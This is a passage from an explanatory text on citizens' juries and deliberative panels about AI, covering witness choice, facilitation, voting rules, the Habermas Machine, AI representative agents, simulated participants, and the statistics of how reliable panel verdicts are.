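Calling witnesses who disagree with each other is the simplest protection against one-sided evidence. According to Fishkin, participants in Deliberative Polls feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that experts disagree. But a debate between two sides can misrepresent a subject that has more than two, as the witnesses in Scotland complained. It can also make a fringe opinion look as common as the mainstream one. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking each witness how many colleagues share their view and checking the answer against a survey or a group Delphi.

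Members can also choose witnesses themselves, but they may pick people who agree with them, and at first they may not know what they need to learn. Two citizens' juries on nuclear waste in South Australia in 2016 dealt with the second problem by starting with witnesses the organisers had selected. Jurors then chose others from a list of contributors to a public inquiry. For an AI panel, such a list should include critics and people harmed by a system, since members can choose only from those listed.

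Private deliberation lets members question an expert's claims without the expert present, but no witness is there to correct a misunderstanding. In Scotland, two of the organisers stayed to answer questions, using only the handbook and the witnesses' presentations. They sometimes challenged the jurors when everyone agreed too readily. The researchers found this useful but recognised that the two organisers could influence the jury. If members instead sent written questions to several witnesses at once and the answers were put on record, the process would be slower but easier for outsiders to check.

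If experts have a vote, the organisers should count it separately, so that people can see whether the experts changed the result. At the Polish assembly, a recommendation needed 42 of the 52 votes. If the 16 experts had voted too, the same proportion would have been 55 of 68. A proposal that only 39 citizens supported could then have passed if all the experts had supported it, while one that 42 citizens supported would have failed if four experts had opposed it.

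Giving experts ballot papers of a different colour would let organisers count their votes separately without revealing names. But if only two or three experts vote, a unanimous result among them reveals how each one voted, so the organisers should warn them beforehand. The organisers should also announce in advance which total decides, because a commissioning body that has seen both totals can pick the one it prefers.

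## Running the discussion and reaching a joint answer

Most citizen panels work in four stages. Members study the subject, discuss it in small groups, draft recommendations and decide which to adopt. A facilitator guides each stage without voting or taking sides.

### What a facilitator does at each stage

On the first day of the screening jury, members might privately record whether they favour setting A or B, so that the organisers can later see who changed their minds. They then read the briefing and hear the witnesses, while the facilitator mainly helps them turn vague worries into questions a witness can answer. "Is it safe?" might become "How many of the 1,500 people with false alarms will have a biopsy?"

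Most of the discussion takes place at small tables so that each person has more time to speak. In an hour, each person gets 90 seconds in a group of 40 and seven and a half minutes at a table of eight. The facilitator invites quiet members to speak and asks people to give reasons for their opinions. If a table agrees quickly, the facilitator can ask someone to make the best case for the other side.

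Facilitators have more influence over drafting than members may realise. Suppose six members write "tell patients that a machine read the scan" and one writes "let patients refuse the machine". A facilitator who files all seven notes under "transparency" has removed the only proposal for a right to refuse. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) quotes a facilitator who considers grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and recommends that members do it themselves. This takes hours, but it lets members see what they are leaving out.

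The facilitator reads out the final wording, checks that everyone understands it the same way, and then runs the vote. Members who disagree need time to write down their reasons, and organisers can easily forget to schedule this on the last afternoon.

### Unequal speaking time

The voting rule can affect who talks most in a discussion. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had groups of five discuss how to redistribute income, varying the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, outnumbered women spoke much less than men. This gap disappeared when the group had to agree unanimously, probably because the others needed the women's consent. It also disappeared under majority rule when women were a large majority. The experiment tested only gender, but the same might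 apply to two disabled members on a jury of 40.

Software can divide speaking time more evenly. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs video discussions in groups of about ten, manages the speaking queue, prompts people who have been silent and steps in when someone is abusive. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants rated the platform's discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures.

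Chwalisz and colleagues object that equal time is not always fair. Some people need longer to make a point, and some prefer to listen for most of a session before they speak. A person describing a missed cancer diagnosis may burst into tears, and a timer should not cut her off. A human facilitator can allow for this, but can also favour an eloquent member without noticing. Showing the facilitator how long each person has spoken would reveal any imbalance without forcing equal turns.

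### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. If six members of a group of eight lean towards setting B, most of the arguments they hear will favour B. Some members may also exaggerate their agreement to win approval, and people become more confident when others agree with them.

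Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in 2005 with about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People from the same city met in small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal, and the Colorado Springs groups generally became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

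These groups were like-minded and had no facilitator or balanced briefing. Experiments in Finland suggest that such conditions make a large difference. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) gave groups discussing immigration a briefing, rules and a facilitator. People who opposed immigration became more favourable to it, even in groups where everyone had started out opposed. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) then had like-minded groups discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland, some with a facilitator and rules and some without. Facilitation and rules largely prevented the polarisation that occurred in the other groups.

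Sunstein's argument therefore applies best to unguided talk among people who already agree. A panel chosen by lot is more varied, but if mostly worried people volunteer for a panel on AI, its discussion groups may start with the shared leaning he describes.

A group can also fail to agree. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues studied this in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), with more than 3,800 people at live events in two countries. Participants rated how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios, then discussed their ratings in groups of three and tried to agree on a single rating. Groups that reached agreement often included people with extreme opinions they were unsure of, and someone who was confident in a moderate opinion. The confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating and seem to have acted as mediators.

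A facilitator can use this finding by asking members how sure they are as well as what they think. But the researchers did not manipulate people's confidence, so something else about these moderates may have made them persuasive. It is also easier for people to agree on a number in the middle of a scale than on one of two screening settings.

### Opinion change in Meta's forums

Most panels measure opinions only before and after the discussion, so their results can include the effect of outside events. Meta's Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford, also survey people who do not take part. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without discussing anything. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*,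 calculated the effect of the forum as

(participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before).

The clearest pattern concerned whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service. The table shows the change in average support minus the change in the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
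|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

Participants became more willing to share their data when they had control over it and less willing when they did not, so their views did not simply shift for or against AI. The pattern was the same in all four countries, although neither change was statistically significant in Germany.

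Most other opinions changed little compared with the control group. Chang and colleagues compared answers to 36 questions in four countries. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. They point out that an opinion can be better considered even if it hasn't changed, but a survey of opinions alone cannot show this.

The control group did not perfectly match the forum participants. The organisers assigned people who had expressed interest to one group or the other, but only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the study. People who give up a weekend may differ from people who only fill in a survey. In Germany, before the forum began, participants rated the use of national organisations as a chatbot's main source of information 0.7 points lower than the control group did. Their support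 then rose by one point relative to the control group, the largest change in that country. Some of that rise may have occurred because unusually low ratings tend to move back towards the average.

About 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents at the forum in October 2024. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they, too, supported agents that remember conversations, especially if users had control, and that they also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

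In November 2025 Meta held a forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), participants considered trade-offs in sharing data and who should decide where people may use the glasses. Glasses can record bystanders without their consent, a problem that chatbots mostly don't raise. The industry-wide forum on AI agents took place the same month. Stanford also uses control groups outside Meta's programme. Its October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law compared 254 participants with 340 people who did not deliberate.

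### Consensus, majorities and rankings

A jury, unlike a Deliberative Poll, has to turn its members' opinions into a joint answer. Suppose the screening system has a third setting, M, which misses 7 ill people and raises 900 false alarms. The 40 jurors fall into three groups according to how many false alarms they consider as bad as one missed case.

| Jurors | One missed case is as bad as | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
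|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 false alarms | A | M | B |
| 11 | 150 false alarms | M | A | B |
| 13 | 250 false alarms | B | M | A |

If each juror votes once and the setting with the most votes wins, the jury chooses A, with 16 votes. If the rules require a majority, M drops out as the least popular first choice and A beats B by 27 to 13. If the jurors compare the settings in pairs, M wins, because it beats A by 24 to 16 and B by 27 to 13. If the rules require 75% support, or 30 votes, the same preferences produce no decision, because no setting gets more than 27 votes against any other.

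Under a consensus rule, the jurors might settle on M, which is nobody's last choice. Consensus gives each member a veto, and the experiment on speaking time suggests that it can help outnumbered members be heard. It also encourages vague wording and pressures the last holdout to give in. A majority vote avoids both problems but can leave 19 of 40 people with nothing they voted for.

A supermajority rule protects a large minority, but it favours whatever happens if no proposal passes. If the hospital would then keep its existing system, jurors who like that system need only 11 of the 40 votes to block a change under a 75% rule. The organisers should therefore tell members in advance what a failed vote means. (The consensus thresholds in Delphi studies raise the same issue.)

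Having panel members rank the options shows compromises that a single vote would miss. Ranking works well here because the settings lie on one scale, from fewer false alarms to fewer missed cases. When options differ in several ways, one majority may prefer A to M, another may prefer M to B, and a third may prefer B to A. No option then beats all the others, and the winner depends on how the organisers count the ballots.

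### The discursive dilemma

A vote can also give inconsistent answers to related questions. Suppose a panel of 30 will approve an AI system only if it is both beneficial and contestable, meaning that people can challenge its decisions. The panel has three equal blocs.

| | Is it beneficial? | Is it contestable? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc (10 members) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second bloc (10 members) | Yes | No | No |
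| Third bloc (10 members) | No | Yes | No |
| Whole panel | Yes, by 20 to 10 | Yes, by 20 to 10 | No, by 20 to 10 |

The panel finds that the system meets both conditions and still rejects it, even though each member's views are consistent. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma, building on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager about courts with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent answers if it must accept every consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike and treat all propositions alike.

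The organisers therefore have to choose whether the panel votes on the two conditions or directly on approval. If it votes on the conditions, approval follows automatically, and the panel can give clear reasons that a regulator could apply to other systems. But it will have approved a system that two-thirds of its members would reject. If it votes directly on approval, the result matches what most members want, but no single reason for it has majority support.

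Voting on the conditions also creates an incentive to lie. Members of the second bloc want to stop the system because nobody can challenge its decisions. If they vote that it is not beneficial, though they believe it is, that condition fails by 20 to 10 and the panel rejects the system.

A high threshold for each condition prevents the contradiction. If at least 23 of the 30 members say yes to each condition, at most seven reject each one, so at most 14 reject the system and at least 16 approve it. For a panel of any size, two conditions each need more than 75% support to guarantee that a majority accepts both. With this threshold, however, a panel split 20 to 10 on each condition would reach no finding on either.

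A direct vote on approval seems better for a decision about one system that the members will have to live with, because it does not impose a result that most of them oppose. The case for voting on conditions is stronger for general rules. Either way, the organisers need to announce the method before anyone votes.

Panels should also publish the reasons on each side, including those held by a minority of members. A developer who learns only that the panel rejected the system by 20 to 10 does not know what to fix. If the report shows that ten members objected only to the lack of an appeals process, adding a good one could turn the result into approval by 20 to 10. A convincing trial might win over the other ten opponents instead. A later panel can also use the reasons to check whether an objection still applies.

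### The Habermas Machine

Writing a statement that most of a group can accept is slow work, and AI can do some of it. Google DeepMind built a system for this purpose and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. It works as follows:

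1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and selects the winners.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the top one.
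6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants rank those and choose between the best old and new statements.

In one experiment, a sixth person in each group also wrote a statement and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human writers were not professional mediators and could not revise their statements after criticism.

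Across three sets of groups, participants moved closer to a common position, with the larger side's lead on a question growing by about eight percentage points on average. Their views did not converge when they only read and rated each other's opinions. Convergence still occurred when the human's statement beat the machine's, so a well-written common statement may matter more than whether AI wrote it.

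Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. In groups where 29% of members were in the minority, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Minorities evidently won concessions in the criticism round.

A virtual assembly of 200 people then used the system in three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no experts, and the system cannot check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a false belief the group already held.

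The system behind these results used a language model that was already dated in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Tessler and colleagues (2026) consider how to include far more people. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, have the system write a statement for each table, then combine the statements in groups of ten, and combine those results again. Residents could check the statement at each level. But a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though it has 100 supporters.

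### Whether AI takes the politics out of deliberation

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues see advantages in this because nobody can dominate the conversation or punish an unpopular opinion, but they accept that people also lose a chance to build trust. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that this process counts as deliberation. They think people learn from the discomfort of facing someone who disagrees, and that the machine removes that discomfort.

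*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several related criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation, so a system built to maximise agreement misapplies his theory. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's training data, its target and its way of combining opinions all contain choices about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart, who also studied the EU's citizen panels, warn that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of participation.

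Their concern is clearest when interests conflict. If a company wants to replace call-centre workers with AI, a statement that everyone values both innovation and fair treatment may win wide approval, but it omits that the company would gain at the workers' expense. A union would point out that conflict and keep fighting over it after the meeting.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y". This answers part of the objection if the system can state the disagreement plainly without losing support, but it does not give the workers any more power.

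AI can help without replacing the conversation. The 40 members of a citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, spoke seven languages between them. Software produced a summary of the day for each member in their own language. A facilitator checked the summaries before members received them, and members could use them as a starting point the next day.

Any use of AI may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI facilitator could therefore drive away many of the people whose objections a panel about AI most needs to hear.

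### Agents that speak for people

With an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and return for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on scale and explores AI representatives that deliberate on a user's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this idea. An agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI model drafts the result.

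The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented invented people and wrote rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. To create real conflict, the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. They measured an agent's success by how closely the final budget matched what its person wanted:

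similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In nearly 6,000 such discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures, and when they spoke later. The model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large gained less. If people could choose their own agents, those who knew this or could pay for a better model might have a greater say, much as confident speakers do in discussions between people.

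The team then tested three versions of the process with 746 people. Participants' ratings averaged 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68% of the gap between the other two versions, but that figure comes from a longer satisfaction questionnaire. On the 10-point rating, agents closed a little over half the gap. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

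In all three versions the other participants were simulated, so the experiment did not compare agents with a citizens' jury. People split evenly when the researchers asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans. Agents could be useful where a jury is impractical, for instance when a decision depends on confidential information or a person wants a say in dozens of policies. Anthis and colleagues recommend using them to extend human participation, not to replace it.

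### What simulated participants cannot supply

An agent that has interviewed a real person at least starts from something that person said, and she can object if it misrepresents her. A wholly simulated participant is a model's guess at what someone of a certain age, job and background would think, and nobody is there to correct the guess if it's wrong. Wrong guesses are most likely when the model has little data about a group, and these are often the people panels already struggle to recruit.

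Simulated participants may also be less varied than they look. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's tendencies as they debated. Agreement among a hundred agents built on one model could therefore reflect that model's tendencies more than the public's views.

Replacing people with simulated participants also removes what they learn from each other. In the budget experiment, participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but the people represented by agents were still interviewed and saw the outcome. If all the participants are simulated, no member of the public changes their mind through the discussion or can later explain that change to their neighbours.

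Chwalisz and colleagues point to the Irish assembly on abortion, where members heard from women the law had affected. A model could write similar testimony, but listeners would have no reason to believe any of it had happened. In the screening jury, a patient who describes weeks of waiting for a biopsy gives evidence about the harm of a false alarm, while a simulated patient's account would only repeat what other people have written about it.

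Before the real jury meets, the organisers could still rehearse by putting the question to a hundred simulated jurors and looking for confusing wording or a missing option. If a simulated juror raises a good objection, the real jurors can consider it on its merits. If none objects, the organisers should still ask a few residents, because the simulated jurors may all have missed the same problem.

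## Checking whether the result is reliable

Suppose the screening jury chose setting B by 26 votes to 14. A hospital manager reading the report may wonder whether another 40 people would have agreed, or whether the result depended on who was drawn in the lottery, which doctor testified or how the organisers worded the question. To find out, someone has to run the panel again, change one of those things and compare the answers.

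### Five ways to repeat a panel

| What the organisers change | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The members | It probably did not depend on who won the lottery or on one persuasive juror | The public may be closely divided, or the two discussions went differently |
| The witnesses | It did not depend on particular experts or their skill as speakers | One group of witnesses left something out or was more persuasive |
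| The wording of the question | Members had a settled view of the trade-off | Members were responding partly to the wording, so neither vote is a safe guide on its own |
| The date, by asking the same members again months later | Members still hold the view when the group is no longer there | Group pressure has worn off, members have forgotten the evidence, or events have changed their minds |
| The kind of panel, by asking both citizens and experts | Neither a lack of training nor a professional interest explains the answer | The two groups disagree about the facts or weigh them differently |

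To test whether different witnesses would change the result, organisers need new jurors, because the old ones have already heard the first witnesses. Some of the new juries must hear the original witnesses, to show how much changing the jurors matters by itself. Four juries of 40 would be enough for a rough test, with two juries for each group of witnesses. Even then, if the witnesses made no difference, chance would produce a gap of about 15 percentage points or more between the two pairs of juries one time in 20.

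When the same members vote again, the organisers should compare each member's two votes as well as the totals. If eight jurors had switched from B to A and eight others from A to B, the result would still be 26 to 14, although two-fifths of the jury had changed their minds. A survey of people who never took part would help separate the fading effect of the discussion from the effect of the news.

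If citizens and experts disagree, the organisers need to know what they disagree about. They can ask everyone how many of the six extra patients would benefit from earlier treatment, and separately how many false alarms would be acceptable to help one such patient. If the experts answer "two" to the first question and the citizens answer "five", better evidence might bring them together. It probably won't if they differ only on the second question.

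Agreement among ten juries would not prove that setting B is morally right. All ten might make the same mistake, such as overlooking the patients with symptoms who wait longer for a scan because the hospital is busy following up false alarms. And if no value of *w* is correct, agreement shows only that many people have similar priorities.

### How far chance can move a vote

Imagine that everyone in a country could attend the sessions, and that 55% of them would then approve an AI system. A random panel of 41 would reject the system if 20 or fewer members approved. The probability of this is

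P = Σ C(41, *k*) 0.55^*k* 0.45^(41 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = 20,

which is about 0.26. The panel would therefore vote against the majority view about a quarter of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite verdicts about 38% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.74), even if the organisers ran both perfectly.

| Support among the informed public | Panel of 21 rejects | Panel of 41 rejects | Panel of 101 rejects | Panel of 401 rejects |
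|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 32% | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| 60% | 17% | 10% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The same reasoning gives a range of uncertainty for a vote that has already taken place. In the screening jury, 65% of members chose B. The usual 95% range is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.65 ± 0.15,

so the vote is compatible with support of roughly 50% to 80% among the informed public. The manager can't tell whether the public would split evenly or favour B by four to one.

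Halving this uncertainty takes four times as many jurors. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) proved a similar rule for more complicated decisions, such as dividing a budget among projects. The required panel size grows roughly with the inverse square of the acceptable error. It also grows with the number of projects, but not with the size of the population, so Luxembourg needs as large a panel as India. Most earlier research studied how to make a panel resemble the population. According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), it is "still quite unexplored" whether the panel's decisions also reflect what the population wants.

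These calculations assume a random draw from the whole public, but organisers select real panels from volunteers, using quotas. Fixing the number of graduates on a panel, for example, reduces chance variation in the panel's opinions only if education predicts those opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, simulated panels from a pool of 1,151 people in the UK. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's level of concern about climate change no better than simple random samples did, and adding quotas for party support barely helped. Only a quota for climate concern itself made a substantial difference. Demographic and party quotas may do just as little to balance a panel's attitudes to AI.

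The calculations also assume that members vote independently, which discussion prevents. A persuasive juror can move five votes at once, and the next panel may have nobody like her. Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective size,

effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of members and *r* is the average correlation between two members' votes. If *r* is only 0.1, a panel of 40 has an effective size of about 8. Its result then reveals about as much as the votes of eight people who never spoke to each other, and the uncertainty grows from 15 percentage points either way to about 33.

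Nobody can estimate *r* from one panel's final vote, but the German planning cell makes an estimate possible by running several panels in the same way. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) describes this format, which Peter Dienel developed in the early 1970s. A typical project puts six to ten panels of about 25 citizens through an identical four-day programme. One in Bavaria in 2001–02, on consumer protection after outbreaks of mad cow disease, had 18 panels and 425 citizens. If 65% of the informed public supported a proposal and everyone voted independently, about 95% of panels of this size would show support between 46% and 84%. A wider spread would suggest that discussions or local conditions were pushing members of the same panel toward the same vote. However, organisers usually merge the panels' work into one report, so readers can make this comparison only if the report also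 gives each panel's votes.

### Two juries on accurate and explainable AI

Van der Veer and colleagues gave the same exercise, weighing accuracy against explanation, to two juries with different members, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website. The organisers matched the jurors to the English population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and approximately by how comfortable they were with automated decisions, a step that the Swiss assembly's organisers omitted.

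Both juries saw the same materials, heard the same presentations and had the same two facilitators. Three outsiders checked the materials for bias towards accuracy or explanation. Jurors discussed the advantages and disadvantages of each system in small groups, then voted anonymously. The table shows the combined votes.

| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
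|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Allocating kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group in Coventry explained its view on kidneys by saying, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. They also thought an explanation would help rejected candidates improve.

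The two juries voted similarly in three of the four scenarios. On recruitment, the Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option. If both juries had come from the same public and each juror had voted independently, a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time. Across four scenarios, the probability of at least one such gap rises to about 7%. Discussion makes large gaps more likely still, so one good argument in Coventry might be enough to explain the difference.

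The preference for accuracy in health care seems unlikely to be due to chance. On strokes, 31 of 36 votes were for accuracy, which is compatible with support of about 71% to 94%. In criminal justice, the fully explained system led the middle one by only two votes, so another jury could easily reverse their order.

Repeating the jury with the same witnesses could not reveal bias in their testimony. On health care, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. On the other subjects, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who might use such systems but would not be subject to their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the comparison between subjects. Another pair of juries could have tested this by hearing from a doctor who must act on a diagnosis that nobody can explain,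 and from an applicant whom software had rejected.

The jurors' other answers suggest that wording matters. For kidneys, 13 of the 36 said it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation. But when the question included the fact that the most accurate system would provide almost none, only 4 said this mattered quite a lot or very much. A survey with only the first question would not have shown how readily people gave up explanations for accuracy.

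Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, partly repeated the exercise with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States. They drew heavily on the British materials but used shorter, three-hour workshops and added other trade-offs, such as accuracy against a right to appeal. They did not publish the votes because the voting procedure varied between workshops, so the votes cannot be compared with those from Manchester and Coventry.

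In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey study, people who had not deliberated used a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability for five uses of AI. They generally preferred accuracy, which suggests that the health care result does not depend on five days of discussion. But the instructions told participants that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, and the juries had started from the same assumption, so the two methods may agree because they share it. The assumption is doubtful because, as van der Veer and colleagues point out, a simple model is sometimes just as accurate as a complex one, and people then don't have to choose.

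Doctors might disagree with citizens, since doctors may have to answer for decisions they can't explain. In a survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred explainable AI. But the physicians weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for it, so the survey doesn't show that the two groups would disagree on the same question.

### Three panels with similar recommendations

Three British and Belgian panels offer a looser comparison, because they considered AI in general and their organisers worked separately. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the recommendations of 11 people from across England who spent several days at events around the UK's AI Safety Summit. The nine messages of the Belgian panel that Petit and Oleart observed appear in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), a report from Belgium's EU Council presidency.

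The Scottish assembly, by contrast, brought together 99 people for one day in March 2026. Most of them represented government, health care, finance, universities and civil society, and the University of Edinburgh wrote the recommendations afterwards. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls it a "stakeholder assembly" and does not mention choosing participants by lottery.

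| Subject | British panel, 2023 | Belgian panel, 2024 | Scottish assembly, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Retrain workers, perhaps with money from employers | Train workers continuously and teach AI in schools | Fund AI skills and teach AI in schools |
| Public involvement | Keep the panel going | Follow up the panel and involve more citizens | Create a permanent citizens' assembly |
| International rules | A global governing body that includes citizens | Global agreements, with the EU taking the lead | Penalties across borders for platforms that fail to protect children |
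| Openness | Share records of an AI model when something goes wrong | Show people how and why a decision was made | Publish a register of the algorithms that government uses |
| Human control | Use AI to "enhance and balance human needs" | Involve people throughout a decision, not only at the end | Use AI to inform clinical and public decisions, not to make them |

Davies works for Connected by Data, which organised the British panel. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, he writes that many of the Belgian messages "resonate" with the British panel's findings. The two panels agree mainly on general principles, such as training and openness, which few people oppose when nobody mentions the drawbacks. The Belgian members were nearly unanimous, but the organisers asked whether they agreed to put each message in the report, and someone could agree to that while having doubts about the message.

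The panels found it harder to agree when a choice meant giving something up. The Scottish participants wanted health data to benefit the public, but reached no firm conclusion on whether companies should have access to it. They agreed that the use of AI in health care should be proportionate to the risk, but did not settle how far it should be used in surgery. The Belgian panel wanted to balance promoting European values with developing AI quickly, but did not decide how much speed to give up.

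The Belgian panel wanted people to be able to explain decisions that involve AI, and gave medical diagnosis as an example. Most of the British jurors, in Manchester and Coventry, gave up the explanation once they learned that it would make diagnoses less accurate. These results don't contradict each other, because nobody asked the Belgians to choose between explanation and accuracy. But a hospital could not have predicted the jurors' choice from a general principle of openness.

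Even on general principles, the panels may have agreed because they heard similar things. Nothing suggests that the three used the same briefing, but experts and journalists tend to repeat the same few ideas. The Belgian members learned about the AI Act, which already required human oversight for some uses, before they recommended keeping a "human in the loop". In Edinburgh, all 13 tables listened to the same talks, and at least 10 of the 13 speakers worked for the university. Several tables then called for a standing citizens' assembly, although the organisers emphasise that they did so independently.

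All three panels wanted the public to stay involved, but people who volunteer for a panel probably favour panels more than those who decline. The organisers also had an interest in the idea. The Scottish recommendation names the University of Edinburgh as the future assembly's partner, and a proposal from the Swiss assembly named the EPFL AI Center's own university as a possible recipient of research funding.

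Writing up a panel's conclusions can change them. The Scottish report recommends "improved mechanisms and guidance" for commercial access to health data. *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, an Edinburgh Futures Institute news article about the same event, reports that participants called for a "statutory public benefit requirement". A company can depart from guidance much more easily than from a law. To check the summary, two people could independently summarise the participants' original notes and publish any differences.

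### Tests that few organisers have run

The two juries on explainability are the clearest case of organisers repeating a panel about AI with new members. Tests with different witnesses are much harder to find. The Belgian organisers changed the speakers before the final weekend, but the same members heard both groups, so nobody can compare a panel that heard only the original speakers with one that heard only their replacements.

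Organisers also rarely check months later whether members still hold the same views. The Belgian panel filled in the same questionnaire at the start and end. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the panel's report warns of lost jobs. The organisers say the figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels". But they had no comparison group, and a change measured on the last afternoon may not last. Sending the questionnaire again a few months later would have taken little effort.

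Large online panels could test the effect of a question's wording with little extra work. If 500 people deliberate in small groups, the organisers can give half the groups one version of the question and half the other. A difference of about nine percentage points or more between the two halves would be unlikely to arise by chance, though discussion within the groups would raise that threshold somewhat.

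The Austrian experiment on scoring job-seekers asked specialists and laypeople the same question, but its groups had only three to five members. A fuller test would give a citizens' jury and a panel of doctors the same briefing, the same amount of time and the same choice between accuracy and explanation.

Expert panels on AI have undergone even less testing. Germany's commission on automated driving, the EU's expert group and the FUTURE-AI panel each produced a single set of rules, and no second panel independently answered the same brief. A second panel would probably have given some different answers, because in medicine a panel's mix of specialties affects its judgments. The agreement rate among OpenAI's clinicians is for individuals, and two panels might agree more or less often than individuals do.

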